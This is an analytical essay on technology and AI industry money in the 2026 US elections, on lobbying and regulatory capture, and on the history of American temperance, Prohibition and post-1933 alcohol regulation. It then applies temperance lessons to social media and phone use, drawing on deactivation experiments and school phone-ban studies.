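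Most of this spending was legal, so no regulator could have stopped it. But the limits on coordination, foreign money and hidden donors need an enforcer, and they had none during the 2026 campaign. The FEC lost its quorum in spring 2025, after Trump fired a Democratic commissioner and two Republicans resigned, and another Republican left that autumn. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the two remaining commissioners, both Democrats, could not hold a meeting. More than 300 cases had piled up, and nearly a third were close to the five-year limit for seeking penalties. The staff still published campaign finance reports, but experienced employees were leaving.

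The Senate was expected to vote on two Republican nominees to the Federal Election Commission on 7 December (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). Their confirmation would give the commission exactly four members, two from each party. Any penalty needs four votes, so all four members would have to agree to impose one.

Leading the Future, the largest pro-AI network, moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The FEC lacked a quorum, so it could not rule on the allegation before people voted.

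### Technology money in the 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Most of the money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced in February that it would give $20 million to a related nonprofit (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections, but Amodei personally gave the network $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

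| Source | Reported money | Political aim | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | About $100 million at its launch, just over $20 million left | Light national rules for AI | Helped defeat Alex Bores in a primary, then lost its largest competitive race in November |
| Public First | About $15 million for Bores alone | Stronger AI safeguards | Bores lost, but the network's side won a House seat in Colorado |
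| Meta | $65 million set aside | Friendlier state policy on technology | Took back $25 million before the vote |
| Elon Musk | $486 million to $515 million | Republican victories | 44 of the 106 candidates he backed lost |

The most expensive contest was a June primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Bores lost even though his side had more money. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain a supporter.

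Its largest spending on a competitive November race was in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews beat the Republican senator it supported, Darline Graham. Andrews had called Graham "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the spending for Graham at $4.8 million, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, at nearly $4.1 million.

Meta concentrated on state politics. Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, reports that Meta's committees issued a refund in October. Johnson and Kimelman (2026), in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, found that Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least a fifth of the money that outside groups raised for California legislative races.

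Musk spent far more than any of these networks. CNBC put his total at $515 million (Porter, 2026, *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed*), and Bloomberg put it at $486 million (Political Wire, 2026, *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs*). According to *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk's political influence* (Cameron, 2026), more than $200 million went on Texas, where Republicans lost both the Senate race and the governorship. Musk said afterwards that he felt "pretty foolish".

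### Whether public anger beat the money

Cameron reads Musk's losses as a sign that money has limited power over elections. White's figures seem to support this. AI and cryptocurrency super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

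But about $64 million of the money spent on the losing side came from the cryptocurrency industry in one race, which Sherrod Brown won in Ohio. AI groups mostly avoided close races in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to such races. Much of the technology money also backed Republicans in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere, so it is hard to separate anger at AI from anger at the party in power.

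The industry's claims of success are also weak evidence. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake boasted that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Cryptocurrency groups did better in primaries, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent on competitive races backed winners.

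This fits a 2018 review of 49 field experiments by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, which found that campaign contact and advertising changed almost no votes in general elections. The effects were larger in primaries, where voters cannot simply choose their usual party. Primaries also attract less attention. A legislator who fears one may change position before anyone spends money. White thinks much of the cryptocurrency groups' influence in Congress came from members' fear of them, and that the November defeats have weakened that influence.

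### Lobbying, appointments and contracts

Companies can also influence government between elections. *The great American techlash* (Ball, 2026) lists what the technology industry wants from Washington, including permission for data centres, electricity to run them, limits on liability and help against lawsuits. Officials can grant much of this without a public vote.

Meta reported spending $24.4 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and about $26 million in 2025, which together exceed the $40 million left in its election committees after the refund. OpenAI reported $1.76 million in 2024, nearly seven times as much as the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000.

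Research on lobbying suggests that companies pay largely for access. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by 24 percent, although they knew as much about policy as before. In an experiment, Kalla and Broockman (2016) had a campaign group ask 191 congressional offices to meet with its supporters. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the offices were told that the supporters were donors.

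A rule on payment apps shows how a company's owner can gain influence over its regulator. In November 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that protects financial consumers, gave its examiners power to inspect the largest apps, including those of Apple and Google. Technology trade groups sued. Musk's company X was preparing its own payment service. Porter notes that Musk's $290 million of election spending in 2024 had helped him become leader of DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting task force. In February 2025 DOGE staff entered the bureau and Musk posted "CFPB RIP". Congress repealed the rule that spring.

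Republicans had opposed the bureau for years and might well have repealed the rule without Musk. But a count of races won and lost would not include this episode, and the 2026 elections did not reverse the repeal. Congress used a procedure that bars the bureau from issuing a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it.

AI companies also hire former officials and sell to the agencies where those officials worked. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, two months after he left the Pentagon. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The military has its own reasons to buy AI, and employers value experience, so neither fact proves a corrupt bargain. But such jobs and contracts give officials and companies reasons to stay on good terms whichever party wins.

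Lobbying can fail too, as it did when the Senate refused to stop states from regulating AI. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business usually gets its way on technical questions few voters follow, but loses much of this advantage when an issue becomes prominent. On his account, anger over data centres can beat a well-funded candidate but has little effect on an inspection rule for payment apps. A regulator with its own staff and information can keep working on such questions when voters are not watching.

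### Teachout on concentration and corruption

Zephyr Teachout, who makes a populist case against monopolies as private government, thinks campaign finance rules address only part of the problem because concentration makes corruption easier. *So Long as Oligarchs Control the Public Square, There Will Be Corruption* (Teachout, 2025) opens with the case of the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. After Kimmel criticised Trump's followers, Brendan Carr, the head of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters with action. ABC suspended Kimmel and brought him back only after a public outcry. Teachout argues that Carr could attempt this only because a few companies own most of American broadcasting.

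She applies the same reasoning to Big Tech. The companies praise Trump, and he exempts them from tariffs and sides with them against the European Union. She blames this on the structure of the industry, not on Mark Zuckerberg's character, and wants to break up large media and technology companies along with the financial system that connects them.

Her main example, the Kimmel case, also supports a different view, because the government was threatening the company. The legal scholar Fred McChesney argued in *Money for Nothing* (1997) that politicians often extract money by threatening a business with a costly rule and then not imposing it. A payment to a politician can therefore be a bribe, protection money or both. In January 2025 Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts after the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Meta had a good legal defence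 and was due to face the federal government in an antitrust trial that spring.

Teachout could reply that extortion is easier when an official needs to frighten only a few executives. But large companies can also afford to resist, and smaller ones do not always resist. In 2025 Trump threatened large law firms, which have many competitors, with the loss of government access and business. Nine firms made deals with him, while four others sued and won in the trial courts. Someone may therefore be more likely to refuse in a less concentrated industry, but each firm must still decide whether it can afford to fight.

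## What the temperance movement and Prohibition did to drinking

The proposal for a moral movement against harmful technology draws on the American campaign against alcohol. Reformers relied on persuasion from the 1820s, organised political pressure from the 1870s and a national ban from 1920. In 1933 the states began to replace the ban with regulated sale. Drinking fell by far the most during the period of persuasion, when reformers had little help from the law.

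### Persuasion, 1826 to 1850

In 1800 most Americans thought of alcohol as food and medicine. Farmers gave hired workers spirits as part of their pay, and shopkeepers left a barrel of whiskey or rum by the door for customers (Aaron and Musto 1981, in *Alcohol and Public Policy*). Ministers condemned drunkenness but saw alcohol as a gift from God.

The physician Benjamin Rush had challenged this view in a 1785 pamphlet. He described heavy drinking as an addiction that a person begins by choice and continues "from necessity". Rush's ideas had little effect at the time, according to Colonial Williamsburg's *Rattle-Skull, Stonewall, Bogus, Blackstrap, Bombo, Mimbo, Whistle Belly, Syllabub, Sling, Toddy*. Rush objected only to spirits and approved of beer and wine.

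Lyman Beecher, a Connecticut minister, turned the medical argument into a moral one in a series of 1826 sermons. In the passages that Lindsey quotes, Beecher argues that anyone who regularly takes spirits for strength or cheer is intemperate long before he staggers. He says that habit creates a demand as hard to resist as hunger. On this view, a moderate drinker was in danger too, and people who served or sold him spirits shared the blame.

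Beecher helped found the American Temperance Society that year. Its organisers worked through ministers, who set up local societies and asked people to sign a pledge to give up spirits. Neighbours knew who had signed, so a person who drank could lose their respect. Aaron and Musto report that 1.5 million people, out of a population of 13 million, had signed by 1835. The number of signers comes from a later prohibitionist historian and may be too high. Other societies gave members some of what the tavern had offered. The Sons of Temperance, which had 230,000 members in 1850, provided company, outings and insurance.

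The historian William Rorabaugh estimated how much Americans drank in this period, and *From Prohibition to Regulation* (Levine and Reinarman, 1991) combines his estimates with later figures. The table shows gallons of pure alcohol a year for each person aged 15 or over.

| Year | Spirits | Cider | Beer | Wine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1830 | 4.3 | 2.7 | – | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| 1840 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
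| 1850 | 1.6 | – | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 1900 | 0.8 | – | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 1915 | 0.8 | – | 1.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 1930 | 0.9 | – | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 1935 | 0.7 | – | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 1950 | 0.7 | – | 1.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 1970 | 1.1 | – | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 |

Cider accounts for more than half of the estimated fall in drinking in the 1830s, but the cider figures are the least reliable part of the estimate because farmers made it at home and nobody counted it. Rorabaugh's series has the same 34 gallons of cider a head for 1710, 1770 and 1790, which suggests a rough guess. The original temperance pledge also did not cover cider. Societies began to ask for abstinence from all alcohol only in 1836, and many members left over it. The fall in spirits, from 4.3 gallons to 1.6, is better evidence of what the movement achieved.

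Taxes do not explain that fall, because the federal government did not tax domestic spirits between 1817 and 1862. State bans do not explain it either, because the first wave came between 1851 and 1855, after most of the fall. Other changes probably helped. Congress abolished the duty on coffee in the early 1830s, factory owners wanted sober workers, and the depression after the panic of 1837 left people with less to spend. Aaron and Musto think some of the change had little to do with the movement, but that the movement probably sped it up. According to Teach US History's *Historical Note on Temperance Reform in the Early 19th Century*, the campaign was most successful in New England and New York. That would make sense if persuasion worked, but these places were also among the first to industrialise.

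The drop also lasted. The movement broke up in the 1850s when the dispute over slavery divided it, yet Americans drank only about two gallons per person in 1900. They had largely switched from spirits to beer, and from 1862 a federal tax made spirits more expensive. This decline is the strongest historical evidence that a moral movement can change a habit without a regulator.

The state bans of the 1850s did much worse. Maine's 1851 law banned alcohol sales, so some sellers charged a high price for a pickle and gave away a drink with it. Thirteen states had bans by 1855, but only five still had them in 1863. Rorabaugh's chapter *Drinking and temperance* says there was "no viable system of enforcement".

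### Organised pressure, 1873 to 1919

In the winter of 1873 women in Ohio began to kneel and pray outside saloons to get them to close. Their crusade led to the Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU), founded in 1874. Under Frances Willard, its president from 1879, the WCTU also campaigned for votes for women, prison reform and a higher age of consent. By 1901 it had persuaded every state to require temperance lessons in schools. Children read in some of the textbooks that alcohol burns the skin off the throat, and many teachers disliked the lessons.

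The liquor trade had changed as well. Aaron and Musto write that brewers owned or controlled nearly 80 percent of saloons by the turn of the century. Brewers lent saloonkeepers the money for their licences, fittings and stock, and the saloonkeepers then had to sell as much beer as they could to survive. Many saloons ignored closing times because they had so much competition. The trade also had political power. Eleven of the 24 aldermen New York City elected in 1890 kept saloons.

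In 1893, South Carolina tried to remove the profit motive from liquor sales. Governor Benjamin Tillman closed the state's 613 licensed saloons and replaced them with 146 public dispensaries, which sold sealed bottles during limited hours to customers who signed a written request. The system soon earned half a million dollars a year. But officials took payments from distillers, local dispensaries ignored the written-request rule, and the inspectors were as corrupt as the people they inspected. The state abolished the system in 1907. Prohibitionists concluded that government could not regulate alcohol at all, but the experience fits equally well with the view that a public monopoly needs honest supervision.

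The Anti-Saloon League, which led the movement from about 1905, concentrated on votes and did not ask its members to stop drinking. It supported any candidate of either main party who would vote against the liquor trade, which gave a small group great influence in a close race. If a Republican expected 5,100 votes and a Democrat 4,900, the League could elect the Democrat by getting 101 of the Republican's supporters, about 1 percent of all voters, to switch sides. Both candidates would know this. One legislator told a League official that he drank as much as ever but would vote the League's way in return for its support.

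The number of dry states rose from 3 in 1906 to 23 in 1916, and in 17 of them voters approved the ban directly. But many of these laws allowed people to order alcohol by post from other states. The historian Jack Blocker, in Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, calculates that alcohol consumption per person still grew by nearly a third between 1900 and 1913.

In 1913 the League began to campaign for a constitutional amendment. The new federal income tax made it easier for the government to give up its revenue from alcohol, and the First World War turned many people against German-American brewers. Congress approved the Eighteenth Amendment in December 1917, and it became part of the Constitution on 16 January 1919, when Nebraska became the thirty-sixth state to ratify it. A year later it became illegal to make, sell or transport intoxicating liquor, though buying and drinking it remained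 legal.

### A revolt against the trade or against drinkers

The political scientist Mark Schrad thinks this last distinction is central to understanding the whole movement. In *Smashing the Liquor Machine* (2021), he argues that prohibitionists around the world opposed a predatory trade in which businesses and governments grew rich by keeping poor and colonised people drunk. His examples include Native American leaders who asked US presidents to keep whiskey traders away, and critics of the Russian state, which earned a large part of its revenue from vodka. He sees temperance as a movement against concentrated power, much closer to antimonopoly than its reputation suggests.

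Prohibitionists described the liquor trade as a concentrated power. A 1907 article, *State Control of the Liquor Business*, calls the licensed trade "one of the strongest combinations of capitalists in the country" and says it decided elections in some large cities. In 1874 a delegate at a convention of Ohio liquor dealers urged his colleagues to give boys free drinks, arguing that each nickel spent this way would bring in dollars once the boys had acquired the taste.

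Some earlier historians saw temperance mainly as an attempt by Protestant, native-born Americans to control everyone else. Richard Hofstadter called Prohibition a "pseudo-reform" in 1955. The sociologist Joseph Gusfield made the most careful case for this view in *Symbolic Crusade* (1963). He argued that an old middle class was losing status to immigrants and city dwellers and wanted the law to declare its own way of life the respectable one, and that enforcement hardly mattered for this purpose.

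Aaron and Musto accept part of Gusfield's argument but object that the movement also pursued practical aims for decades. The movement's history suggests that both readings are right about different people at different times. In the 1890s Willard wanted an alliance with the Populists, and her wing of the Prohibition Party called for public ownership of the railroads and an income tax. The Populists feared losing immigrant voters, and in 1896 the Prohibition Party rejected Willard's approach in favour of a single issue. The Anti-Saloon League later opposed one powerful industry with the help of others, taking donations from business leaders, many of whom hoped that sober employees would work harder. Schrad's reading therefore fits the movement's language and early alliances better than it fits the organisation that won the amendment.

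### The Volstead Act and its enforcers

Congress passed the Volstead Act in October 1919 to put the amendment into effect. The act defined any drink with more than 0.5 percent alcohol as intoxicating, which ruled out even weak beer and surprised many people who had voted only to close the saloons. It also had wide exceptions. People could keep alcohol at home for themselves and their guests, doctors could prescribe it, clergy could buy wine for services, and factories could use industrial alcohol.

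Each exception needed policing. A distiller could sell 10,000 gallons of alcohol to a perfume maker that existed mostly on paper. The perfume maker sent most of it to bootleggers and shipped a little cologne to a wholesaler, with false records to account for the rest. Prohibition agents could not investigate beyond the first sale. Grape growers sold blocks of concentrate with a warning not to leave the dissolved juice in a cupboard for twenty days, because it would turn into wine.

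In 1920 Congress provided little more than $2 million for 1,500 Prohibition agents, whose salaries alone, averaging $1,500, would have used up the whole sum. Congress was spending more on meat inspection. There was about one agent for every 70,000 Americans. The Anti-Saloon League had asked Congress to exempt the agents from civil service rules so that committed prohibitionists could get the jobs, but many jobs went to friends of politicians instead. In 1921 the government dismissed 100 agents in New York at once for misconduct.

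The League had expected state and local police to do most of the enforcement, since the amendment gave the states and the federal government "concurrent power" to enforce it. Blocker adds that the League avoided asking for a large federal force because southern politicians, who defended states' rights, would have objected. Some states did very little. New York repealed its enforcement law in 1923, leaving enforcement there to federal agents. Many prohibitionists also saw less need for a large police effort because they believed drinkers would lose the habit once nobody tempted them.

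Although enforcement was weak overall, the historian Lisa McGirr argues in *The War on Alcohol* (2015) that police and agents concentrated on immigrants, Black Americans and the poor, while richer people drank with little fear of arrest. In some places private groups also enforced Prohibition. In Williamson County, Illinois, she writes, the Ku Klux Klan raided the homes of Italian and other immigrant families. She also argues that Prohibition helped build the modern federal system of policing and prisons.

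A presidential commission reached similar conclusions about class in 1931. It noted that workers resented employers who drank but who wanted their staff kept from temptation, and that wealthy people could usually get pure liquor while poorer people risked poisoning. The commission as a whole still favoured keeping Prohibition and enforcing it better. One member, Henry Anderson, disagreed. "We have prohibition in law but not in fact", he wrote in a statement reproduced by the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy.

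McGirr's evidence helps to explain why the ethnic interpretation of the movement has lasted. It also suggests that a law with too few enforcers can still have an effect, because agents who were unable to stop the trade could choose whom to arrest.

### How much people drank under Prohibition

Nobody could record illegal sales, so economists have had to estimate them. The best-known attempt is Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991). They used records of deaths from cirrhosis of the liver, deaths from alcoholism, hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis and arrests for drunkenness. They estimated how closely each followed alcohol consumption in years when alcohol was legal, then worked backwards from the records of the 1920s to estimate how much people drank.

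They found that drinking fell to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level at the start of Prohibition, then rose to between 60 and 70 percent over the next several years. If the starting point is the 1915 figure of 2.4 gallons, people drank roughly 0.7 gallons at the lowest point and 1.4 to 1.7 later. Consumption stayed about the same just after repeal.

None of the four measures is perfect. A damaged liver may recover fairly quickly when a person stops drinking, but cirrhosis takes years of heavy drinking to develop, so deaths from it are slow to reflect an increase in drinking. Arrests depend on how strict the police are. But an earlier estimate by the economist Clark Warburton, which used different evidence, also puts consumption in the late 1920s well below the prewar level.

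Warburton found that the fall in drinking was entirely in beer. Between 1911–14 and 1927–30, beer drinking fell by about 70 percent, while wine drinking rose by 65 percent and spirits by 10 percent. Beer is bulky and spoils, so it was hard to smuggle. The Cato Institute cites figures from the period showing that beer prices rose by more than 700 percent and spirits prices by 270 percent. Working-class people, who had drunk mostly beer and had less money, cut back the most.

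It is harder to say how much of the decline the ban itself caused. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) found that Prohibition had a modest effect and may even have increased drinking, a very different conclusion from Miron's earlier paper. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that state bans made little difference to cirrhosis deaths, and that federal policies before 1920 may have contributed to a fall in deaths that began before Prohibition. During the war the government had raised alcohol taxes and restricted brewing and distilling. Warburton calculated that, after Prohibition's first three years, drinking was no lower than it had been under these measures. People clearly drank less in the 1920s than before the war, but taxes and limits on production might have achieved much the same reduction.

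*What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition* argues that partial bans have since brought large health benefits with acceptable drawbacks and little enforcement. This lesson counts against the need for a strong enforcer. A partial ban needs less policing because most drinkers can still buy something legally, whereas the Volstead Act gave every beer drinker a reason to break the law.

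### State stores and licences after 1933

Voters kept supporting Prohibition long after its failings were obvious. In 1928 they elected Herbert Hoover, who supported it, as did 80 of the 96 senators. Blocker thinks the Depression led to repeal, because governments needed tax revenue and people needed jobs. Levine and Reinarman add that rich opponents, led by Pierre du Pont, feared that mass lawbreaking would weaken respect for property. On 5 December 1933 Utah became the thirty-sixth state to ratify the Twenty-first Amendment, which ended national Prohibition and left most decisions about alcohol to the states.

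The states already had a plan. John D. Rockefeller Jr., a former supporter of Prohibition, had paid for a study by the lawyer Raymond Fosdick and the engineer Albert Scott, who published *Toward Liquor Control* that October. They offered two systems:

- **A state monopoly.** A public authority would run its own shops and sell spirits, wine and stronger beer in sealed packages for people to drink elsewhere.
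- **Licences.** A single board, appointed by the governor, would decide who could sell alcohol. Brewers and distillers could not own bars or tie them to exclusive contracts.

Fosdick and Scott preferred the monopoly. They predicted that unless society took the profit out of selling spirits, it would face endless conflict with "a traffic that thrives on excess". South Carolina's monopoly had failed, but others were working in Canada and Scandinavia. In January 1934 a policy institute that Rockefeller supported published a model law, and about 15 states adopted it almost word for word. Many others used its version for licences.

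The new agencies had most of what the prohibition agents had lacked. They could set opening hours, limit the number of shops and bars in a town, restrict advertising and make manufacturers report how much they produced and shipped. Because they could also take away a licence, which was worth a lot of money, most owners followed the rules without much policing. Taxes needed more care, because drinkers would go back to their bootleggers if Congress set the rate too high. The Senate Finance Committee's *Tax on Intoxicating Liquor* (1933) records that Congress opened hearings on the subject six days after repeal.

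Levine and Reinarman judge that the system worked very well at making alcohol sales orderly and lawful, as its designers wanted. Bars closed on time, crime around alcohol fell and the subject dropped out of the news. But regulators found it easier to deal with a few large companies than with many small ones, and by the end of the 1930s four corporations made about four fifths of the country's spirits.

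### Whether regulation kept drinking down

Drinking stayed low for a generation after repeal. American Heritage cites 0.97 gallons in 1934 and an average of 1.54 from 1936 to 1941, compared with 2.60 before the First World War. The 1934 figure is probably too low, since bootleggers were still operating and some states were still dry. Consumption did not return to its 1915 level until about 1970.

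State agencies deserve only part of the credit. The Depression left people with less money for drink, and the Second World War followed. Prohibition may also have changed habits, as Blocker argues, citing polls in which 42 percent of Americans said in 1939 that they did not drink and 38 percent still said so in 1960. All of these explanations could be true, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

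Other countries are a better comparison because they regulated alcohol without banning it first. Levine and Reinarman report that in Australia deaths from cirrhosis fell from about 9 per 100,000 people in 1912 to fewer than 4 in 1933, under a series of controls on sales. In 1916 the British government bought the entire alcohol trade around Carlisle, where munitions workers had doubled the adult male population. It cut licensed premises from 203 to 69, stopped Sunday sales and served food, and drunkenness fell quickly.

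Aaron and Musto think Prohibition failed because it created no groups with a stake in keeping it. They write that no reform movement can survive "unless it is rooted in new institutions". The fall in drinking before 1850 is an exception, since it outlasted the societies that promoted it. Aaron and Musto's claim fits the twentieth century better, when a national industry was spending heavily to win new drinkers and dry laws alone had not stopped consumption from rising.

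A regulator also has to keep the movement's aim. Many of the states that chose a monopoly were short of money in 1933 and had to buy their first stock from distillers on credit. They came to rely on the income, which gave them a reason to sell more. Their shops and licensing boards had no duty to reduce heavy drinking, a task Rockefeller had left to schools and health services. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* describes the 1930s to the 1960s as a time when alcohol problems were mostly ignored. Congress set up that institute in 1970, when Americans were drinking slightly more than they had in 1915.

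## Temperance applied to phones, feeds and chatbots

Between 1830 and 1850, Americans cut their drinking sharply with little help from the law. Several writers now hope to reduce screen use the same way, although most also want some legislation.

### Lindsey, Garfinkle, Bregman and Auchincloss

Lindsey proposes four targets: social media, especially among the young; watching and scrolling alone; the decline of reading in print; and political news as entertainment. He wants people to feel slightly uncomfortable when they turn to a screen, as if they had walked into a disreputable bar at midday. Parents would see teenage phone use the way they see teenage drinking. Campaigners would boycott cable news, sponsor book clubs and encourage neighbours to watch things together.

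He takes his tactics from Lyman Beecher, who campaigned first against drinking by ministers and then against employers who served spirits at work. Each success made one setting safe before the movement moved on to the next. School phone bans fit this pattern well.

Garfinkle shares Lindsey's aims but doubts his method. In *Post-Extinction Event Project No. 2*, he argues that willpower alone rarely cures an addiction, and that addiction to distraction is unusually hard to notice because it leaves no evidence like a gambler's shrinking bank balance. The rewards also stay novel, because a buzzing phone may bring a message, a video or a voicemail. In his essay for the Niskanen Center, he adds that many of these alerts signal possible contact with other people, which can help people recover from other addictions.

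He is partly right about awareness. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) gave some of about 2,000 American smartphone users a tool for limiting their own future screen time. The tool cut their use of the most tempting apps by 16 percent, so many of them must have known they had a problem. The economists estimated that poor self-control caused 31 percent of social media use, and that people were only partly aware of this weakness.

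The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman gave the last of his 2025 BBC Reith Lectures at Stanford in November. He warned Silicon Valley that public anger might produce a broader movement, "as fierce and unstoppable" as the one against alcohol, according to *Rutger Bregman on Fighting For Humanity In the Age of the Machine*, from Stanford's Corporations and Society Initiative. In *Tempering the power of the machine*, Bregman says that the first wave of big technology captured people's attention and that AI companions will try to capture their affection. He notes that temperance activists demanded higher taxes, stricter licensing and even prohibition, and he advises companies to avoid provoking something as drastic. As evidence he cites polls in which people favor more regulation by three to one. But large majorities have distrusted social media companies for years, and Congress has done little about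 it.

Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, wants to tax platforms for their users' attention. In an interview that Hot Air's *A Plan to Tax Your Attention* (2025) reproduces, he argues that platforms buy this attention, but the exchange escapes sales tax because no money changes hands. His December 2025 bill would take 50 percent of a company's digital advertising revenue above $2.5 billion a year. A company with $10 billion of such revenue would pay half of $7.5 billion, or $3.75 billion. According to PolicyRisk's *Education Not Endless Scrolling Act*, the money would be split equally among local journalism, tutoring and vocational education. *Lawmakers Unveil New Bills to Curb Big Tech's Power and Profit* (Alter, 2025) describes two companion bills, on platforms' legal immunity and on child safety.

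Derek Thompson compared the advertising tax to cigarette taxes, but the tax, like Meta's settlement payments to the states, would leave Instagram free to use. Although Meta would keep only half of each extra advertising dollar, it would still profit from an extra minute of scrolling because that minute costs almost nothing to provide. The tax might change behaviour more if it led platforms to charge for subscriptions. NOTUS (2026) reported in May that no major social media bill was close to passing Congress.

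### The cost of quitting alone

A person who gives up whiskey can keep in touch with friends she also meets outside the tavern, but giving up TikTok may be harder if her friends stay on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, using experiments with more than 1,000 American college students.

The researchers first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then repeated the question, asking students to assume that the other participants at their university had also been offered money to deactivate. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants, including themselves, to deactivate together. The answers could affect real payments, which gave students a reason to be honest. The researchers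 promised to carry out the joint deactivation if they could recruit two thirds of the students at a university.

| Average among active users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they need to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they need once others have an offer to quit | $39 | $37 |
| What they would pay for everyone to quit together | $24 | $6 |
| Implied cost of being the one person left out | $79 | $53 |

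If a world without TikTok is valued at zero, using TikTok is worth −$24 to the average user, because she would pay $24 to reach that world. Quitting alone would make her another $55 worse off, so being left out costs her $79 in total. She therefore keeps an app she wishes did not exist. Someone who wanted 1,000 such students to quit one at a time would have to pay them $55,000, whereas the students would pay $24,000 for all of them to quit at once.

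Once other students had an offer to quit TikTok, the payment users wanted for leaving fell by only $16, and about 72 percent still wanted to be paid. This is discouraging for a movement that relies on persuasion, because many students would apparently like everyone else to leave while they stayed. A pact that takes effect for everyone together has a better chance than a campaign that persuades one person at a time. Wait Until 8th, an American parents' group, uses such a pact. Parents promise not to give their child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, but the promise takes effect only when ten families in the same school grade have signed.

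Users also disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. About 60 percent of TikTok users would pay for everyone to quit, but only 46 percent of Instagram users would. Only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have disliked the apps more than most. When the researchers ran the same experiment on map apps, students wanted to keep them, so the method does not simply make people say they dislike technology.

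Users who wished the platforms did not exist most often said they stayed for fear of missing out. In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) conclude that a company can win users by making life worse for people who stay away. They suggest voluntary coordination, taxes and limits for children, but think their results most strongly support regulating design features that penalise non-users, such as showing posts only to people who have an account.

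### Experiments in quitting and school phone bans

People who leave social media tend to feel slightly better. In a study of more than 1,600 American Facebook users, Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid a random group $102 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterms. Those who left gained about an hour a day, saw more of their friends and family, and knew less about the news. Their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They also used Facebook about a fifth less in the weeks after the experiment, so a break can weaken the habit.

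A much larger experiment before the 2020 election, with about 35,000 people, found that leaving improved emotional state even less, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. In both experiments most of the participants' friends stayed on the platform. If the theory of Bursztyn and colleagues is right, people might gain more by leaving together.

School phone bans test this, because a whole class gives up its phones at once. Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy (2016) studied 91 English secondary schools and found that test scores rose by about 6 percent of a standard deviation after a ban. The weakest pupils gained most, with scores rising by about 14 percent of a standard deviation. Dany Kessel and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis in Sweden and found no gain. In Norway, Sara Abrahamsson (2024) found less bullying after bans, better grades among girls and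 almost 60 percent fewer specialist consultations for girls' psychological symptoms.

These studies compare results before and after schools banned phones, so other changes at those schools could have affected the results. Alp Sungu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem with a randomised trial of nearly 17,000 Indian college students. Collecting phones before class raised grades by about 0.09 standard deviations.

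The evidence on wellbeing is weaker. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools, 20 that restricted phones and 10 that allowed them. Pupils at the stricter schools used their phones about 40 minutes less during the school day, but the schools couldn't control use at home, and total daily use and mental wellbeing were about the same in both groups.

### Australia's age limit

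Australia also tried to change what happened at home. Since 10 December 2025, it has required social media companies to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. The government has compared the law to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*.

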